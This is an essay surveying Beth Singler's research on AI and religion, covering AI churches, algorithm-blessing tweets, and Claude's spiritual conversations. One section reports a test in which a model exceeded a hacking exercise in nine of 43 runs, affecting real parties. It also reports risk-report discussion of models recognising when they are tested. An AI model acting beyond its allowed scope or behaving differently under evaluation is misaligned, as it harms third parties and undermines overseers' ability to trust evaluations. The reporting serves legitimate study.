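In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) recommended methodological agnosticism, Singler's practice of withholding judgment on whether beliefs are true. They also recommended watching for "criti-hype", criticism that inflates the industry's claims about its technology by repeating them. These recommendations are hard to combine, because calling a warning hype means judging that it exaggerates.

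In their chapter, Singler and Eiviler also confuse the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement with the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. They quote the statement but call it the "pause letter", and their footnote links to the open letter. The letter's signatories asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The May statement did not call for a pause, so Altman and Hassabis could sign it and keep building AI. The mistake affects the argument because the charge of hype fits executives who describe their own product as immensely powerful much better than it fits people who demand a halt to work on it. Singler had identified the statement correctly in her 2023 essay.

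In the same passage, Singler and Eiviler discuss a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban on AI development. They compare this with the human resistance in the *Terminator* films, although Yudkowsky had told Singler in an interview that such films did not interest him. In making this proposal, Yudkowsky was plainly not trying to hasten the arrival of a superintelligence.

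In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, an essay for the Sea of Faith Network, Singler wrote that her position between hope and despair about AI shifts with the issue. She objects to AI's environmental harm, the exploitation of workers in poorer countries and the use of authors' work without their consent. She also fears that machine-written text is strangling human knowledge like bindweed in a garden, and thought this might put her "closer to the apocalypse fearing AI Doomers".

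### Harder critics and tests of existing systems

Other writers have taken the comparison further than Singler. At the 2018 symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali suggested that talk of existential risk is a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for maintaining white dominance. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, published an essay that treats the singularity as "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". Grba finds religiosity and "intellectual charlatanism" in speculation about AI.

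Grba's best argument, though, is that Nick Bostrom never explains how a superintelligent machine would come to exist. Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined how such a machine might take over the world. His defenders would have to answer this objection on technical grounds even if fears about AI were not influenced by religion.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies argued for discounting the risk from AI because claims about it resemble religious apocalyptic claims. The essay disputes the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 per cent from AI and about 0.1 per cent from climate change. The student was 95 per cent sure that the resemblance exists and should lower the credibility of claims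 about AI, but did not know by how much.

The essay's argument is stronger when it compares track records. All 17 climate models in one assessment correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate, whereas AI researchers had often overpromised. But the main examples of broken promises date from 1973 and 1992, long before AlphaGo. The failure of every past prediction of human extinction also proves little because, as the student recognises, nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. The student still considers AI a real risk.

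Unlike Roko, people who warn about AI can now point to tests of existing systems. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave a hacking exercise with internet access to Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so the result does not show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

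Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It supported this conclusion with several separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as if its models recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

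METR, an independent evaluator, examined this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low. They gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

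The company argued that the danger was low and the reviewers criticised its evidence, so this dispute has little in common with prophecy. Culture may still influence which dangers people test for, and no test of a 2026 model can show that a later one will threaten humanity. Inherited stories could have the most influence when people reason from present systems to future ones, so scholars of religion have good reason to study that reasoning. But dismissing the nine runs would still require finding fault with the experiment.

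## AI gods and new religions: the later work in Cambridge and Zurich

In September 2016, seven months after joining the Faraday Institute, Singler spoke in Wolverhampton to the British Association for the Study of Religions. In her curriculum vitae, Singler (2026) lists the talk as "The Possibility of a Religion: Artificial Intelligence, Science Fiction and New Religious Movements". A year later she gave the lecture *Artificial Intelligence (as God) in Science Fiction* (2017) at the institute's summer course.

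When Singler gave the first talk, few people knew that Levandowski had already filed articles of incorporation, in 2015, for the church of AI that she later cited. According to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, his purpose became clear only when *Wired* broke the story two years after the filing.

### Churches of AI

Levandowski called his church Way of the Future. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the University of Zurich, Ritter describes its aim as creating and worshipping a divinity based on AI. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler recalled Levandowski's argument that such a god need not throw thunder and lightning, and that if it can do everything a god can do, it is in effect a god. She compared this to the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by how well it converses. She said religious believers would find the idea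 ridiculous, but people who think humans have always invented their gods would see nothing new in it.

The church closed, and Levandowski revived it in 2023. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated a report from other websites that the church had already drawn a "couple thousand people", without explaining whether they had joined, attended anything or only signed up online. Ritter later described the group as disbanded, so its present size is unknown.

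The Turing Church has a fuller theology. It grew out of earlier transhumanist groups, and one of its founders, the futurist Giulio Prisco, published *Tales of the Turing Church* in 2018. Prisco expects humanity to find gods among the stars, build AI gods, become gods and use technology to resurrect the dead. He offers two models of God. In one, intelligent life gradually gains complete mastery of space and time. In the other, a "Sysop", or system operator, runs a computer simulation that we all live in.

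Theta Noir celebrates a future "superorganism born of code, destined to recreate us", according to AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler*. In *"New" New Religious Movements*, Mercer and Trothen list Theta Noir and the Turing Church among religious transhumanist groups but give no membership figures for either. Singler's 2020 article also gives none for the Turing Church.

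These groups differ from implicit religion in Bailey's sense because their founders openly use religious language. Singler does not have to argue that they resemble religion, as she did with the transhumanists who denied it. But it is hard to know how seriously to take the founders. Prisco wants to "hack religion" and has suggested using existing faiths as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas. An outsider could call that marketing, although missionaries also think about how to spread a message.

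By Prisco's account, most transhumanists prefer to leave God out. Mitchell Howe, who wrote an online guide to Yudkowsky's Sysop idea, objected that a Sysop would expect no worship, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. Singler sets this objection beside Prisco's theology, in which a Sysop already runs our universe. The objection does not apply there, because Howe was describing a machine that people might build.

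### "Blessed by the algorithm"

In 2020, Singler, by then at Homerton, published a study of people who had not necessarily joined any such group. While following public talk about AI on Twitter, she had noticed users who described themselves as "blessed by the algorithm". A search found 181 tweets with the phrase, posted between 7 September 2014 and 9 October 2019, about three a month. Singler sorted them by hand into seven types.

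| Subject of the tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| Success or failure of the user's own videos, posts or games | 31 |
| Recommendations, such as songs | 19 |
| Success or failure in gig work | 33 |
| A blessing with no context | 54 |
| Specifically religious elements, such as altars or prayer | 15 |
| Complaints | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one of these | 19 |

The most popular example came from a driver for Lyft, an American company whose software assigns passengers to drivers. In March 2018 Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, reported overhearing the driver say, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm". Drivers cannot see how the software chooses between them, and Singler suggests this may encourage them to feel that it has a will of its own.

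Users had several ideas about how to win the algorithm's favour, including money, prayer and virtue. One accused a successful video-maker of signing a deal with the devil. Some wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural, which Singler thinks the technology encourages because each platform has its own algorithm. Only seven tweets in the same period used the opposite phrase, "cursed by the algorithm".

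Singler argues that such language counts against the secularisation thesis, because religious ways of thinking have continued in the kind of setting where the thesis predicts they will decline. She is also wary of the idea that AI fills a space God once occupied. That idea can imply that religion has already gone, and that people only ever turned to it out of need.

The tweets are weak evidence against the thesis, because its defenders usually mean that fewer people believe, worship or obey religious authorities. An atheist can say "goodbye", which began as "God be with you", without weakening that claim. Singler also searched for a phrase containing the word "blessed", so she could not learn how many drivers called themselves lucky after a good day. Even in this sample, only 26 tweets, about one in seven, had a specifically religious element beyond the phrase itself. One of those users liked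 the phrase as a "non religious" version of "peace be with you", which a defender of the thesis could cite as support.

The tweets were also not independent of one another. In March 2018, the busiest month, many users were responding to Coleman, who was repeating a driver's remark. Nobody had asked the driver what he meant, and one user assumed he was joking.

Singler acknowledges that the phrase was rare and some of the tweets were parody. She argues, as in her work on Jediism, that jokes can still lend a new religion legitimacy, and she suggests that groups such as the Turing Church benefit from this. But she doesn't show that a joke led anyone to join the Turing Church, and she concedes that showing an effect offline would take a much larger study. Interviews with drivers could show whether any of them pray to the algorithm or change how they work to please it.

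### The "thrift gods"

In 2023 the journal *Debates do NER* published a special issue on the article, with responses by Marta Kołodziejska, Jacob Boss, Carly Machado and Giulia Evolvi and a reply by Singler. According to a later summary by Singler and Eiviler, her reply addressed the awkward comparison with people who feel blessed by a pair of jeans or thank the "thrift gods" for a find in a shop, which few scholars would call theism.

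Singler answered that the thrift gods do not shape anyone's life, whereas algorithms already determine outcomes in finance, health and on battlefields. Everyone else has to live with the results of systems that people and companies design. She also thought metaphors for AI multiply because nobody knows which category it belongs in. This develops her earlier idea of AI as "mind out of place", from the *Zygon* article.

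Her answer is a good reason to study how people talk about algorithms, but it does not show that their talk is religious. A mortgage lender also decides real outcomes, and borrowers rarely call it a god. The secrecy Singler noticed in the Lyft driver's case may explain such language better than power does. Many of the tweets concerned much smaller matters than her reply suggests. Only 36 were about gig work, and some just celebrated a good playlist.

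### "Will AI create a religion?"

In her special-issue introduction from the Faraday years, Singler had argued that AI might prompt new religious movements. Many people had asked her at public talks whether AI would create a religion. In *Will AI Create a Religion?*, Singler (2023) examined other people's answers, which she collected from social media, blogs, science fiction and published interviews. She found that the meaning of the question depends on the speaker's view of where religion comes from.

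People who think human beings make religions may ask whether AI will make them in the same way, or will inspire people to do so, as natural phenomena and charismatic figures have. Those who believe religion comes from God or gods may instead ask whether a machine could have a genuine religious experience, and may also worry about false religions. In 2024, at the British Christian festival Greenbelt, someone asked Singler whether AI would lead to "fake religions", and she questioned the word "fake".

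Singler and Eiviler list three kinds of "no" and nine kinds of "yes" from the article. Among people who thought religion came from a lack of intelligence or rationality, some said AI would therefore never create a religion, and others said it would because it would be just like us. This supports Singler's view that the answers reveal more about people's ideas of religion and AI than about what will happen. The list counts kinds of answer, not people, so it cannot show that most people expect an AI religion. Singler noticed that most answers were a firm yes or no, which she attributed to how people offer opinions online. People with no strong view may not have answered.

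### Rejection, adoption and adaptation

Singler's textbook *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (dated 2025 but published in 2024) uses twenty case studies to describe what she calls the "entanglement" of religion and AI. She took the word from Courtney Bender, a scholar of American spirituality, and uses it to mean that religion and AI shape each other and cannot be cleanly separated. The book divides religious responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation, a scheme that builds on ideas from the same special-issue introduction.

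Lemasters (2024), in *Beth Singler Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates rejection with Christians who use the story of original sin to justify opposing AI. Rejection can also mean atheists in the AI world dismissing religion as irrational. As an example of adoption, AI and Faith's reviewer cites the animatronic elephants that have replaced live ones in some Hindu temple rituals. Adaptation is slower and less deliberate. For example, when congregations moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, some members changed their views of whether a digital space could be authentic.

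The elephants and the online services show a weakness in the scheme, since neither needs AI. Singler told Ritter that people may use AI in virtual worship without realising it, which is fair, but much of this history would have been the same with ordinary video software. Adoption and adaptation are also hard to tell apart, because adopting a prayer app may change how someone prays.

The second half of the book covers transhumanism, AI religions and posthumanism, the idea that something else will or should replace humanity. It returns to Roko's Basilisk, Singler's first case from the Faraday years. Singler also describes how the public often fears a new religious movement, then stereotypes it and finally mocks it. She expects AI religions to face the same treatment.

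Lemasters, a philosopher, said the book exceeded expectations as an introduction and recommended it for teaching. But it does not discuss in depth whether religions should adopt these technologies, and philosophers may want more on that question. AI and Faith's reviewer, a Christian, was more worried about the industry than about future machines, because technology leaders promise a glorious future and ask people to have faith in it. The International Society for Science and Religion gave the book a prize in 2025.

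### Conversations with Claude

Singler had mostly studied what people say about AI before *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), which examined an AI system's statements about itself. In March 2024, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had two conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The first conversation ran to 43,000 words and was mainly about consciousness, while the second ran to 14,000 and mainly concerned the end of the world and spiritual transformation.

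In the first conversation, Claude wrote that it was unsure whether it was truly conscious. It later imagined becoming a "digital bodhisattva"; in Buddhism, a bodhisattva seeks enlightenment to help others. In the second, it played Maitreya, the Buddha whom Buddhists expect to come, and called itself "Maitreya-Claude". It also described the exchange as "mythic roleplay" and said that it was still an AI assistant.

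Shanahan and Singler treated Claude's words as an ethnographer treats an informant's and traced where the ideas came from, without trying to settle whether Claude was conscious. They found material from Hinduism, Buddhism, Judaism, Christianity, Gnosticism and modern paganism, along with references to *The Matrix*, but no specifically Islamic terms. Claude also used Moravec's term "mindfire", which Shanahan had introduced. The mixture reminded Singler of the New Age believers she had met in her earlier fieldwork.

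The two authors recognised that the comparison has limits. An ethnographer tries not to lead an informant, but Shanahan had steered the conversations towards these themes. This version of Claude also did no computing between its replies, so a phrase such as "I often think" could not mean what it would mean for a person. The authors also suggested that Claude's slightly inaccurate quotation of a Buddhist mantra may reflect how it generates text rather than full understanding, but this point is weaker because human believers misquote scripture too.

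Later tests make Shanahan's influence look less important. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at Anthropic, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that conversations between Claude models repeatedly drifted towards spiritual themes, with Sanskrit terms and long silences, even some that had begun as hostile exchanges. The models evidently tend towards such language, but this does not show that they hold religious beliefs.

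Shanahan and Singler also described the online communities around such conversations. Some members believe in "hyperstition", the idea that a story can help make itself come true. They hope stories about benevolent AI will enter the training data of future models and make those models kinder. This resembles Singler's account of prophecy in the *Zygon* article, but here the believers explain the mechanism themselves.

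In 2024, an AI agent trained on similar conversations began to promote an obscene internet joke as a prophecy. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after it, and the total value of the coins passed $500 million in little more than a week. This is poor evidence of worship, because speculators can buy a coin just to profit from its price. The authors still thought that religious and political movements centred on AI were likely to grow. They noted that Spiritualists had needed a medium to contact a non-human being, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot can now talk to one.

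### Chatbot gods and the Zurich project

Singler calls belief in such beings "LLM-theism", after large language models. Her chapter on the subject, "What is a God?", appears in a German anthology, Neumaier, Radermacher and Wilkens's *Künstliche Religion* (2026). CERES, a centre for religious studies in Bochum, describes the chapter as an analysis of new conceptions of God and the patterns of interpretation behind them. In her Sea of Faith essay, Singler wrote that every week people send her accounts of "spiritual" encounters with chatbots. They chose to write to a scholar of AI and religion, so their accounts cannot show how common the experience is.

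In a 2026 newspaper-style column, Singler argued that chatbots can set off religious experiences and contribute to new movements, whether or not anyone intends it. DIZH's *Religious apps and AI* (2026) quotes her asking, "What use is a god in your pocket if he no longer answers?" A company can alter or withdraw the chatbot that believers talk to, a problem most religions do not face.

Since January 2025, Singler has led a project called "Post-AI Religion and Religious AI: Reciprocal Disruption and Futures", according to the University of Zurich. She and Eiviler use "post-AI" for a society that AI has already changed, rather than one that has left AI behind. They also distrust the word "disruption", which the industry favours, and plan to test whether the changes are as new as people claim. Eiviler studies both robots and the people who build them. A doctoral student, Accursio Graffeo, is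 studying AI new religious movements, the subject of Singler's 2016 talk in Wolverhampton, and Singler has a chapter on them forthcoming in a handbook edited by Geraci.

The newest groups fit the older picture of a religious movement less well because, as Mercer and Trothen observe, many exist mainly online and have no fixed place or central charismatic leader. Their most unusual example is the Church of Molt, also known as Crustafarianism, which they describe as a church for AI systems rather than humans. They do not assume that its members are conscious, and they give no membership figure. The church looks like a case of AI creating a religion, a possibility Singler studied in 2023. To judge whether AI really created it, a researcher would need to find out how much of its teaching the systems produced unprompted and how much their human users requested.
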